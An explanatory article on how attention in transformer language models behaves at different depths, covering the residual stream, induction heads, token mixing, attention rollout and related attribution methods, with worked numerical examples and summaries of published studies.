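# Attention in Early and Final Layers of Large Language Models: Whether Findings at One Depth Hold at Another

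## Attention, layers and what it means for a finding to hold at another depth

A large language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. Almost all such models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to move information from one word to another. For each word, numerical attention weights give the share of the result that comes from each word it can draw on. Anyone with access to the model's internals can read these weights, and researchers have often used them to explain what a model does.

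A transformer computes attention in every layer, and large models have dozens of layers. GPT-3, for example, has 96. Many published explanations show only the last layer's attention weights. Whether such an explanation also holds for earlier layers depends on what each layer receives as input, what later layers do with its output, and what "holds" means.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

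A language model's tokenizer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A lookup table then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*, using vectors of 512 numbers. They added a second vector to each embedding to mark the token's position, because their attention formula ignores token order.

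"Attention Is All You Need" introduced a translation model with two stacks of six layers, an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder for the translation. Many later language models keep only the decoder. Each layer in these models has an attention part followed by a feed-forward network. The feed-forward network processes each position separately, so only attention passes information between positions.

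Each part computes something from the vector and adds the result back rather than overwriting it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. Leaving aside a rescaling step (layer normalization), the stream at any depth is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores become the probabilities for the next token.

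Because layers only add to the stream, information stays there until a later layer cancels it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this. The stream also gets crowded. They estimate that the layers below the midpoint of a 50-layer model contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Treating the stream as a simple sum can also mislead, because each layer's output depends non-linearly on everything beneath it, so changing one word changes the later terms of the sum as well as the first.

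### One head on three tokens

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, eight per layer in the 2017 model. A head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Comparing the query at one position with the keys at others determines where the head attends, and the values are what it collects from there. "Attend", "read" and "write" are the field's usual verbs for this arithmetic. For all positions at once, the formula is

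softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values as rows, and d is the length of a query or key. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), a mathematical monograph, also sets the calculation out one position at a time, which is easier to follow by hand: score each pair of positions, turn the scores into weights, then take the weighted sum of the values.

Take the sentence "the cat sat", with one token per word, d = 4 and some arbitrary numbers:

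| Token | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| cat | (0, 2, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 3) |
| sat | (2, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 2, 0) | (1, 1) |

At "sat", the dot products of the query with the three keys are 0, 4 and 2. Dividing by √4 gives 0, 2 and 1. Softmax raises e to each of these, giving 1, 7.389 and 2.718, and divides each result by their total, 11.107. The attention weights are then 0.090 on "the", 0.665 on "cat" and 0.245 on "sat". The weighted sum of the values is (0.335, 2.240). A fourth matrix converts this sum back to the width of the residual stream, and the head adds the result to the stream.

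A decoder also blocks every position from attending to later ones, because otherwise the model could look up the word it has to predict. At "cat", the head can attend only to "the" and "cat", and the same arithmetic gives them weights of 0.731 and 0.269. At "the", it can attend only to "the", which gets all the weight. The table of all these weights is the head's attention pattern.

Dividing by √d keeps the scores in a workable range. If the components of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. For the 64-dimensional heads of the 2017 model, the standard deviation is therefore 8. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores of that size would push softmax into a region where its gradients are tiny, which would make training harder.

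### Where a head attends and what it writes

If the value for "cat" in the example is changed to (0, 0), the attention pattern stays the same, with 0.665 of the head's weight on "cat", but that position now adds nothing to the head's output. Elhage and colleagues saw a similar effect in small trained models, where some heads default to a particular token when nothing in the text matches, and the value vector at that token is small. They therefore multiplied each weight by the length of the value vector to show how much the head moves from each position. Later work uses the term "attention sink" for a position that draws a lot of attention but carries little content.

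The example involves two parts of an attention head. The QK circuit determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit determines what it writes from there. Let xᵢ be the residual stream at position i. The score between positions i and j is xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ / √d, where W_QK combines the query and key matrices. The head writes the sum over j of Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ at position i, where Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight and W_OV combines the value and output matrices. A picture of the attention weights shows only what the QK circuit produces.

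Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to justify treating the two separately. They imagine running the model once to record every attention pattern, then running it again with those patterns held fixed. In a model made only of attention layers, and without the rescaling, the output scores are then a linear function of the input tokens, and only the OV side remains to be explained.

The split between the QK and OV circuits also affects behaviour visibly. In one-layer models, researchers found heads that raise the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". The QK circuit makes both "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and the OV circuit then raises the scores of both "mind" and "bay". A single head with this arrangement must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", errors that nobody could predict from the attention weights alone.

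### Why the same formula does different work at different depths

Vaswani and colleagues describe their layers as identical, meaning that the layers share a design. Training gives each layer its own matrices. Even two layers with the same matrices would do different things, because they receive different inputs.

A first-layer head reads only token embeddings and their positions. Position aside, its QK circuit is a table that lists how strongly each token in the vocabulary attends to every other. A second-layer head also reads what the first layer has written, so where it attends can depend on the words around a token as well as the token itself.

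The clearest case of a head that depends on an earlier layer is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues analysed in two-layer models. Suppose the tokenizer splits the name "Dursley" into "Durs" and "ley", and "Durs" has just appeared in a text for the second time. A first-layer head that attends to the preceding token has already recorded, at the position of the first "ley", that "Durs" came before it. The second-layer head at the new "Durs" has a query that matches this record, so it attends to "ley" and raises the score of "ley" as the next token. Induction heads also worked on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. In these experiments, they developed only in models with at least two attention layers, because the second head needs the record written by the first.

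A head's depth can therefore allow it to do things that are not apparent from its formula, but how far trained layers specialise is a separate, empirical question. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, describes a 2019 analysis of BERT, a model that reads text in both directions. Individual heads picked out grammatical relations, such as the direct object of a verb, and heads in the same layer often had similar attention patterns. The survey takes this as a sign that layers learn specialised functions. The evidence is suggestive, but heads with similar patterns can have quite different OV circuits, and BERT fills in missing words, which is a different task from predicting the next one.

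### Why people look at the final layer

Even the encoder of the 2017 model produces 48 attention patterns for a single sentence, across six layers of eight heads each. Showing them in one picture requires choosing or averaging, and the last layer is a natural choice because it sits next to the output. In *Decoding the Multimodal Maze*, Kibria, Lafond and Arslan (2025) reviewed studies from January 2020 to January 2024 on explaining attention-based models, mostly models that combine inputs such as text and images. They list analysing only the final layer's attention scores among the most common attention-based methods. The reason they give for using the final layer is that it encodes abstract features that best represent the relation between input and output.

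Their examples come from medicine, biology and other fields. In a study of depression, one group displayed the last layer of a BERT-based encoder to show associations in patients' health records, but did not specify how it had combined the heads. Three others averaged the heads of the last attention layer. A group studying models for program code averaged over all decoder layers instead. It is harder to say from a review of this scope how common final-layer pictures are in research on text-only language models.

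In *C2-Cite*, Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to attach citations to the sentences it generates. To show what the training had changed, they compared heatmaps of the last decoder layer's attention matrix in an ordinary model and in theirs. In their model, the sentence after a citation marker puts much more weight on the sentence before it, which they interpret as a tighter connection between the two. One term in their training objective pushes later tokens to attend to earlier citation markers, so some shift in attention was to be expected. Removing that term cut their measure of citation quality by 17% on average over three datasets, a result that doesn't depend on the heatmap. The heatmap doesn't show whether the link between the sentences first forms in the last layer or many layers below it.

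Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer in 2017 with pictures of attention that all came from a late layer, layer 5 of 6. Some showed heads linking "its" to what it refers to.

### Three things "it transfers" can mean

Suppose a study reports that a final-layer head attends from a verb to its subject, and someone says the finding transfers to layer 10. They may mean that the same attention pattern appears in layer 10. They may mean that some head there does the same job, such as supplying the subject so that the verb can agree with it. Or they may mean that the study's method of reading attention weights is also valid in layer 10, even if it reveals different patterns there.

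A finding about where a head attends can hold at another depth even when a finding about what the head copies does not. Suppose a head in layer 1 puts all its weight on the preceding token and copies that token's identity. In "the cat sat", it copies "cat" to the position of "sat". Now suppose a head in layer 2 has the same attention pattern, but its OV circuit copies what the layer 1 head wrote. At "sat", this head also puts all its weight on "cat", but the layer 1 head wrote the identity of "the" at that position, so the layer 2 head copies "the". Assuming that a head uses the word at the position it attends to therefore gives the right answer in layer 1 but the wrong one in layer 2.

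Elhage and colleagues call such a pair of heads a virtual attention head, whose attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns. They often saw heads that attend one token back but none that attend two back, and they suggest that virtual heads may attend two tokens back instead.

Two heads can do the same job with different attention patterns. One head can move "cat" to the end of a long sentence by attending to "cat" directly, while a late head can do so by attending to the verb, if an earlier head has already copied "cat" to the verb's position. A method can also carry over to another depth when neither the pattern nor the job does. For example, switching off a head and measuring the change in the answer is the same experiment in any layer.

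Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, draws similar distinctions between ways a finding can carry over from one model to another. Heads in two models may share a function, a position in the stack, a stage of training at which they emerge, a relation to other components, or a region of weight space. He tested some of this on heads that attend to the preceding token, in four sizes of the open Pythia models, each trained from nine random starting points. The heads emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps across the models, but their position varied considerably more, especially between sizes. The layer where a head appears in one model is therefore a weak guide to its layer in another, even for one of the simplest kinds of head.

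Trott also notes that an attention pattern is necessary but not sufficient evidence of what a head does. The same caution applies when comparing two layers of one model, which also receive different inputs.

### Two distances

In a model with L layers, an attention head in layer ℓ follows ℓ − 1 layers and precedes L − ℓ others. Each earlier layer may have moved information between positions, and each later layer may rework the head's output.

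A count of routes gives some idea of the scale. Between one layer and the next, information can either stay where it is in the residual stream or travel through one of the heads. With eight heads that makes nine options per layer. Ignoring the feed-forward networks, a six-layer model offers:

| Layer of the head | Routes from the embeddings to the head | Routes from the head to the output |
|---|---|---|
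| 1 | 1 | 59,049 |
| 3 | 81 | 729 |
| 6 | 59,049 | 1 |

Most of these routes may carry almost nothing. Elhage and colleagues found that chains of two heads passing content along contributed little to the predictions of the two-layer model they analysed, though they expected such chains to matter more in larger models. One has to measure how much mixing a trained model does.

In a late layer, an attention weight shows which position the head reads, but not necessarily which words the information came from, because the vector at that position may by then hold material from all over the preceding text. Which position the head attends to can also depend on a word that gets little weight. For example, the induction head attends to "ley" because "Durs" came before it, but a plot of its attention pattern highlights "ley".

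A first-layer attention weight does correspond to a particular word, because the vector at that position holds only an embedding and a position. But the weight's effect on the answer remains unclear. A head that attends to the preceding token seems to use the previous word to predict the next, but this description leaves out its role in induction, where it influences what a head in a later layer attends to. Its direct effect on the output scores can be small even when its total effect, including effects through later components, is large.

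Both difficulties apply in the middle of the stack. A head in layer 48 of GPT-3 has 47 layers below it, so its attention weights don't reliably show which words it draws on. Another 48 layers follow it before the model produces an answer.

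## Relating late-layer attention to the words of the input

Attention plots usually label each column with a word. These labels become less reliable in deeper layers because the vector at each position contains more information from other words.

Suppose a model is given "The keys to the cabinet still" and has to choose between "work" and "works" as the next word. An early head may have copied information about "keys" to the position of "cabinet", and a late head at "still" may then attend to that position and retrieve the information. A plot of the late head's attention would make it look as if the model relied on "cabinet", which takes "works", when it had used the correct noun, "keys".

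Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, list three common practices that assume a vector keeps the identity of its word. Researchers visualize attention between vectors as attention between words, add up the attention to one position over several layers, and train classifiers to read a word's properties from its hidden vector. Brunner and colleagues cite the original transformer paper as an example of the first.

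### How much of a word stays at its position

To measure token mixing, Brunner and colleagues asked how strongly each input word affects each hidden vector. They took the gradient of the hidden vector with respect to each input embedding, which shows how the vector responds to a small change in that embedding. A word's share of the influence is the size of its gradient divided by the sum of the sizes of all the gradients. They applied this method to the 12-layer version of BERT, using 408 sentences averaging 58 tokens.

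The median share contributed by a position's own word fell from 30.6% after the first layer to 14.4% at layer 6 and 10.7% after the last layer. This is still far more than the roughly 1.7% each word would contribute in an even split over 58 tokens. The position's own word was always the largest single contributor in the first three layers, but another word contributed more for 18% of tokens at layer 6 and for 30% in the last two layers. Most of the contribution from other words came from close neighbours, though distant words contributed more in the later layers.

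Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Telling BERT's Full Story*, used the same gradient method to test attention weights directly. They ran 1,800 short examples through the same version of BERT. They then compared each head's weights with the share of its output that the method traced to each vector entering the head's layer, and with the share it traced to each input word.

Within a layer, attention and gradients agreed well, with a Pearson correlation above 0.7 for all but two heads and above 0.85 for 90% of them. When the comparison was traced back to the input words, agreement fell quickly with depth. After four layers the correlation was below 0.5 for most heads, and in the last four layers the median was below 0.25. The within-layer comparison serves as a control for the gradient method. Since attention and gradients match when no mixing has happened in between, a flaw in that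 method is unlikely to explain the mismatch in deeper layers.

The mismatch also affects conclusions about whole layers. BERT's early heads attend mostly to preceding tokens and its later heads mostly to following ones. The gradient shares of the later layers are spread much more evenly over both sides, because the vectors that the later heads attend to already contain a good deal of earlier text. Reading the later maps as maps of words would therefore wrongly suggest that these layers collect what comes next in the sentence. Similarly, some heads put most of their weight on the separator, a special token that marks where a sentence ends. Pascual and colleagues found that the separator's vector had accumulated general context, so these heads were collecting material from the whole input.

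These figures come from BERT, which attends in both directions. A decoder blocks attention to later positions, so mixing depends on a token's place in the text as well as on the layer. The BERT figures are therefore a reason for caution about late layers in general, but a poor estimate for any particular decoder.

### Whether the word can still be identified

A vector can contain information from many words and still reveal which word it started from. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map from BERT's hidden vectors back to the input embeddings, then found the closest input token in the same sentence. This method identified the right token 93% of the time in the last layer. Without a trained map, the lookup worked well up to layer 4 and then became steadily less accurate.

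They also tested maps trained on one layer on the other layers. A map trained on layer 1 recovered fewer than 70% of the tokens at layers 11 and 12, while one trained on layer 12 recovered 94% there and even more on most earlier layers. BERT evidently stores a word's identity differently at different depths, and a method fitted to late layers worked much better on early layers than one fitted to early layers did on late ones.

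Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, are more pessimistic. They looked for relations such as "Labradoodle" to "dog" in attention maps, but abandoned the approach after testing its assumptions. They report that by the middle layers, the similarity between a token's hidden vector and its original embedding had "dropped substantially". They also shuffled the token embeddings, swapped positions and added noise to the attention scores, and the maps still looked linguistically structured.

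The paper doesn't report the size of the drop in similarity or a score for how linguistic the disturbed attention maps looked. The drop is also weak evidence that word identity is lost. The comparison resembles the lookup without a trained map, which failed in BERT's later layers even though a linear map could still find the word. The shuffling result would matter more if it were quantified. If a late attention map looks sensible even when the input is scrambled, its appearance is little evidence about the model.

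Work on decoder models also suggests that information about the input survives in the hidden states. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different texts lead to different hidden states in transformer language models, and found no collisions in billions of tests on six models. They also built an algorithm that reconstructs the exact input from the hidden activations. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) applies the theorem to GPT-2's last layer and treats the remaining difficulty as how to recover the text efficiently. But a proof that the text is recoverable in principle doesn't show that the next layer's heads use that information, or which part of it they use.

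A more practical measure is how easily a simple classifier can identify the word. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results from linear probes trained separately on each layer to identify the input token. The probes did very well in the earliest layers and worst in roughly the middle half of the network. Accuracy partly recovered after that, then fell again near the end. In these models, treating positions as words may therefore be riskier in the middle layers than in the late ones.

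The vector at a position sometimes represents a different unit from the token at that position. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) describes experiments on words that were split into pieces although the model's vocabulary also contains them whole. The experiments compared the vector at the last piece with the embedding of the full word. From layer 8 the vector usually matched the full word, and accuracy peaked at over 80% in layer 15. In the earlier example, where "Dursley" is split into "Durs" and "ley", a head that attends to "ley" at that depth may well be reading something closer to "Dursley".

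There is some evidence that context displaces information about the original token. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) reports that in GPT-2 Medium, the token and context parts of the vector point in partly opposite directions, with a cosine of about −0.35. The original token may still be useful to deep layers. In *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?* (2026), a 12-layer model had a direct route from the original token to the value vectors of later layers. When the model could add the original token and the residual stream together, it learned much larger coefficients for the token. Standard models have no such route, so they must compute these value vectors from the residual stream alone.

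These decoder results all concern what a vector contains. None of them includes per-head correlations like those Pascual and colleagues measured, so how closely late attention weights in a current model correspond to the input words still has to be measured in that model.

### Attention rollout step by step

One way to get from positions back to words is to combine a layer's attention weights with those of all the layers below it. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout for this purpose. It needs only the attention patterns and takes three steps:

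1. In each layer, average the patterns of all heads into one matrix W, with one row for each position that attends.
2. Replace W with A = 0.5W + 0.5I, where I is the identity matrix. This gives half the weight to the residual path, along which a vector keeps its own content.
3. Multiply the matrices from the last layer to the first: R = A_L A_(L−1) … A_1.

The method treats each weight as the proportion of information that passes between two positions. A route's share is the product of the weights along it, and a word's total share is the sum of the shares of all its routes. Matrix multiplication does both calculations at once.

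Take a decoder with two layers and three tokens. Suppose that, after the second step, the weights are:

| Layer and position | On position 1 | On position 2 | On position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, position 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 1, position 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Layer 1, position 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Layer 2, position 3 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.55 |

The last row comes from raw attention weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. A plot of the final layer would therefore show position 3 attending to position 2 eight times as strongly as to position 1. Rollout gives:

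- word 1: 0.05 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.265
- word 2: 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.295
- word 3: 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.44

Words 1 and 2 now have almost equal shares because 0.4 of the content at position 2 came from word 1 in the first layer.

The order of multiplication affects the result. *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) prints the factors in the opposite order, from first layer to last. In the example, that order would give word 1 between 0.14 and 0.19 and word 2 between 0.37 and 0.42, depending on the second layer's weights at position 2. Much of the raw map's misleading emphasis on word 2 would return. The code behind a paper doesn't always match its printed formula, so this may be only a misprint, but anyone copying the formula would get wrong results.

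Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer encoder they had trained to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in a sentence, one at a time, with an "unknown" token and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They then compared these scores with the attention of the classification token, a special token whose final vector the model uses to make its prediction. The table shows the mean rank correlations over 2,000 sentences.

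| Layer | Raw attention | Rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 |
| 4 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

Rollout did much better than raw attention from layer 2 upwards, but worse in layer 1, where information from different tokens has not yet mixed and the two methods differ only in the half weight that rollout gives the residual path. Using one method for every layer would therefore have been a mistake, even in this small model. The results also varied a lot between sentences, with standard deviations from 0.24 to 0.52.

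Rollout's advantage over raw attention was smaller in DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, trained to classify sentiment. In the final layer, the correlation with input gradients was 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout, with standard deviations of about 0.2. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) criticises the original tests because they compared rollout only with raw attention and used no benchmark whose relevance labels were independent of the network.

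In decoders, rollout is also biased towards early tokens. The first position can attend only to itself, so any share of attention that reaches it when the layers' attention matrices are multiplied stays there, and each further layer adds more. Attention sinks at the first token strengthen this bias. Abnar and Zuidema warned about it and advised correcting for the number of positions each token can attend to before using rollout on a decoder.

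### Whether weights measure information at all

Rollout corrects for the layers below but treats each attention weight as a measure of importance. Jain and Wallace had disputed this assumption in "Attention is not Explanation" (2019). They argued that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should produce a different prediction. Neither held reliably in their experiments. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) summarises the exchange that followed.

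Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that the second test was unfair because it changed the attention scores but not the rest of the model, which had been trained together with them. They instead trained whole models to use different weights. Such models were easy to find, but their weights did worse on a simple diagnostic task, which suggests that the original weights had captured something useful. In their view, attention can be one explanation of a prediction without being the only one. They largely accepted the first test and its result.

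As Brunner and colleagues point out, Jain and Wallace and Wiegreffe and Pinter studied recurrent networks with a single attention layer. These networks also mix words, since each vector carries information from its neighbours, but they don't do so through stacked attention layers. The dispute is mostly about how closely attention weights are tied to the model's answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter's defence therefore doesn't establish that position 5 in layer 10 represents word 5, nor does Jain and Wallace's criticism show that a first-layer map is inaccurate about where a head reads.

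Brunner and colleagues extended one part of the criticism to every layer of a transformer. An attention head in BERT outputs a weighted sum of 64-dimensional value vectors. If the text has 512 tokens, at most 64 of those vectors can be linearly independent, so there are at least 448 independent ways to change the weights at a position without changing the head's output. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 removes at most one of these. The head still computes one definite set of weights, but part of that set may not affect its output.

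Effective attention is the part of the attention weights that affects a head's output. In BERT, raw attention peaks at the separator in the middle layers and at punctuation between layers 10 and 12, but both peaks disappear in effective attention. Comparing raw maps from different depths would therefore show a clear change of pattern that made no difference to the heads' output. For this reason, Pascual and colleagues used only examples of up to 64 tokens.

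Attention can also mislead when there are no earlier layers. Lopardo and colleagues analysed a classifier with a single attention layer and proved that its attention weights and gradients capture different things. In their example from a sentiment model, attention ranked "popular" as the most important word in a sentence, while none of the other methods did. Attention weights are never negative, so they also couldn't show that "questionable" had counted against a positive classification.

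### Adding what rollout leaves out

Rollout treats attention weights as a direct measure of influence. It also ignores the size of the value vectors, skips the feed-forward layers, averages away the differences between heads, and assumes that the residual path always carries exactly half of the signal. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore describes rollout as a picture of propagation through attention, which may differ from what happens to the hidden states. Several other methods restore some of what rollout leaves out, but they usually sacrifice something else.

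Norm-based methods multiply each attention weight by the length of the value vector, as Elhage and colleagues did. GlobEnc adds the residual path and layer normalization to this calculation. It then combines the layers of a BERT-type encoder by rollout, using the results instead of the raw attention weights. *FrugalPrompt* (2025) uses GlobEnc to find the influential words in a prompt.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, also take direction into account. Two large vectors that point in opposite directions cancel, so length alone can overstate both. Their measure for position j, with weight α, transformed value v and attention output o, is

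c = α · (‖v‖ / ‖o‖) · cos(o, v)

The contributions add up to 1 and may be negative. For the head on "the cat sat" in the earlier worked example, leaving out the output matrix, the measures compare as follows:

| Measure | the | cat | sat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.090 | 0.665 | 0.245 |
| Weight × value length, as a share | 0.037 | 0.821 | 0.142 |
| Contribution weight | 0.006 | 0.871 | 0.123 |

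Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested the measures on four decoder models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Mistral, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and DeepSeek). They ranked the tokens by each measure, set the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens to zero at every layer, and recorded how much worse the model predicted the text. They did not remove attention sinks, because doing so distorts the comparison. Contribution weights gave the best ranking at every removal rate. Raw attention gave the worst ranking, and taking the length of the value vectors into account improved it.

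This is good evidence, from fairly recent decoders, that value vectors matter. It doesn't address mixing, because the measure covers only how much a position contributed within one layer, so treating that position as the word "cat" in layer 20 is as doubtful as before.

Gradient times attention estimates how much each attention weight affects the answer by multiplying the weight by the gradient of the output score with respect to it. A weight of 0.2 with a gradient of 1.5 scores 0.3, which is higher than the 0.06 for a weight of 0.6 with a gradient of 0.1. The gradient passes through everything above the head, including the feed-forward layers, so the method accounts for later processing, at least for small changes to the weight.

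Some versions use only the final layer. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, set negative gradients to zero and then average the products over all layers and heads. This average includes the early layers that a final-layer version misses. But it also combines the scores for position 5 from every layer, even though the vector there is a different mixture in each one, a practice Brunner and colleagues warned about.

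Relevance propagation starts with the score for one answer and works backwards through the whole network, dividing the score at each step among the inputs that produced it. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* describes a method that computes relevance for every head in every layer and combines it with gradients through the attention graph, removing negative contributions on the way. The resulting map depends on the answer, whereas rollout gives the same map for every answer. AttnLRP, a later relevance propagation method, also has propagation rules for the softmax and the matrix products inside attention. The result depends on the rules chosen for dividing the score, and more than one choice is reasonable.

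**Separate routes.** Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, build a graph of the paths that contributed to a prediction. They begin with the final vector at the last position and split it into the parts that were added to produce it. The parts are what each head wrote from each position, the output of the feed-forward layer, and the residual path. If the parts z add up to y, the closeness of each part is

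max(‖y‖ − ‖z − y‖, 0)

where the length of a vector is the sum of the absolute values of its components. Its importance is its closeness divided by the total. For the three parts of the head in the table, this gives 0.035, 0.775 and 0.190. The algorithm drops parts below a threshold and repeats the procedure one level down for the vectors that remain.

This approach keeps the heads separate, includes value vectors and feed-forward layers, and measures the residual path's share instead of fixing it at half. It also needs only one run of the model. Ferrando and Voita's analysis took 5 seconds on one task. An automated search based on activation patching, which swaps internal values between runs, reportedly needed 8 minutes for the same task.

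When Llama 2-7B processed 1,000 sentences, its attention heads and feed-forward layers were generally more active in the earlier layers. The last feed-forward layer was an exception and had high importance. Since it comes after the last attention layer, even a final-layer attention map leaves out a substantial step before the output. The method treats each feed-forward layer as a single block and takes the attention weights as given, so it can trace what a head copied but not why the head attended there.

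### A comparison with expert judgement

Chen and colleagues compared three of these methods on the task of recognising biased sentences in the news, for which trained experts had marked the words that made a sentence biased. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, a model of the same type with a different training procedure, on this task. The experts marked an average of 1.72 tokens in each biased sentence, about 6% of its length.

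To score an explanation, Chen and colleagues used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen highlighted token ranks above a randomly chosen other one. A score of 0.5 is what random ranking would give, and 1 is perfect. With ordinary training, the averages were:

| Model | Last-layer attention | Rollout | Gradient × attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.523 | 0.497 | 0.583 |
| BERT-large | 0.554 | 0.515 | 0.621 |
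| RoBERTa-base | 0.492 | 0.426 | 0.687 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.470 | 0.484 | 0.620 |

Rollout did slightly worse than last-layer attention in three of the four models, and in three it scored below chance. Most of the standard deviations are between 0.2 and 0.3, so the differences between the two methods are small compared with the variation. If the code used the printed order of multiplication, the rollout scores would also be unreliable. The safest conclusion is that rollout doesn't automatically fix a final-layer explanation.

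Gradient times attention performed best in every model, and in this study it too used only the final layer. Mixing may do limited damage here, since a position's own word usually remains its largest contributor in BERT. The gradient could then help by filtering out positions that get a lot of attention but barely affect the prediction. The experiment can't confirm this because it didn't include a version of the gradient method that traces the scores back through the lower layers.

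Agreement with experts also does not measure whether the models used the highlighted words. It shows that an explanation is plausible, but a faithful explanation identifies what the model relied on, which may be something no expert would mark. Chen and colleagues tested plausibility and faithfulness separately. To test faithfulness, they masked the highlighted words and checked how much of each model's behaviour a small set of heads could restore. The RoBERTa models had some of the highest agreement with the experts but often did comparatively badly on the faithfulness test, while several BERT models showed the opposite pattern.

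## Comparing attention patterns across all layers

Checking whether layers attend to similar positions is simpler than tracing attention back to words, and can be done first. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads produces 1,024 attention patterns for a single text, too many to compare by eye. Researchers therefore reduce each pattern to one or two numbers and plot these against depth. These numbers leave out some of the information in each pattern, so studies that use different ones can reach different conclusions about the same layers.

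### Summarising a pattern in one number

Row entropy measures how widely a position spreads its attention. For weights a₁ to aₙ, it equals −Σ aⱼ log aⱼ, which is 0 if one position gets all the weight and log n if all n positions get equal weight. Mean attention distance is how many tokens back a head attends on average, which is Σ aⱼ(i − j) at position i. The sink score of a position is the average weight it receives from all positions in the text. A layer's sink rate is the proportion of its heads whose sink score for the first token reaches a threshold, such as 0.3.

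Here is how five invented heads compare at the fifth position of a text:

| Where the head attends | Weights on positions 1 to 5 | Entropy (bits) | Mean distance | Weight on first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere equally | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 2.32 | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| The first token | 0.96, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.32 | 3.9 | 0.96 |
| The preceding token | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.96, 0.01 | 0.32 | 1.1 | 0.01 |
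| Its own position | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| The first and the preceding token | 0.33, 0, 0, 0.67, 0 | 0.92 | 2.0 | 0.33 |

The heads that attend to the first token, the preceding token and their own position have the same entropy, although they behave very differently. Mean distance distinguishes them but is easy to misread. The last head in the table never attends two tokens back, yet its mean distance is 2, the same as for the head that attends everywhere. A long mean distance in a deep layer could therefore mean that heads retrieve information from far back in the text, or only that they attend to the first token.

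The sink score measures only the attention to one position. The threshold removes more detail, since a layer's sink rate is 0 if all its heads score 0.29 and 1 if they all score 0.31.

These numbers also depend on the length of the text. Early positions in a decoder have few others to attend to, so the first token receives much of their attention even when a head spreads it evenly. Such a head has a sink score of 0.31 on a text of nine tokens and 0.05 on a text of 100. On a short example sentence, a score above 0.3 is therefore very weak evidence that a head attends disproportionately to the first token.

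### Three phases of depth

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, plotted row entropy and sink rate against depth in decoder models, and proposed that attention goes through three phases. They call the account Mix-Compress-Refine:

| Relative depth | Typical attention |
|---|---|
| 0–20% | Diffuse, over many earlier tokens |
| 20–85% | Mostly on the first token |
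| 85–100% | Sharp and local, such as a position attending to itself or to the preceding token |

Most of the evidence comes from six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, which processed 7,500 grade-school maths problems. Code, web text and harder maths gave similar curves. The study also covers models with 70 to 120 billion parameters, but with only one maths problem, so the results for these larger models are much less certain.

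The boundaries are approximate. In some models the diffuse phase lasts only one layer, and Gemma 7B has heads that attend to their own position in its early layers. The late phase depends on how a model represents word order. Most of the six models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. The late heads in these models become sharp, while Bloom 1.7B, which doesn't use rotary embeddings, goes back to more diffuse attention in its late layers.

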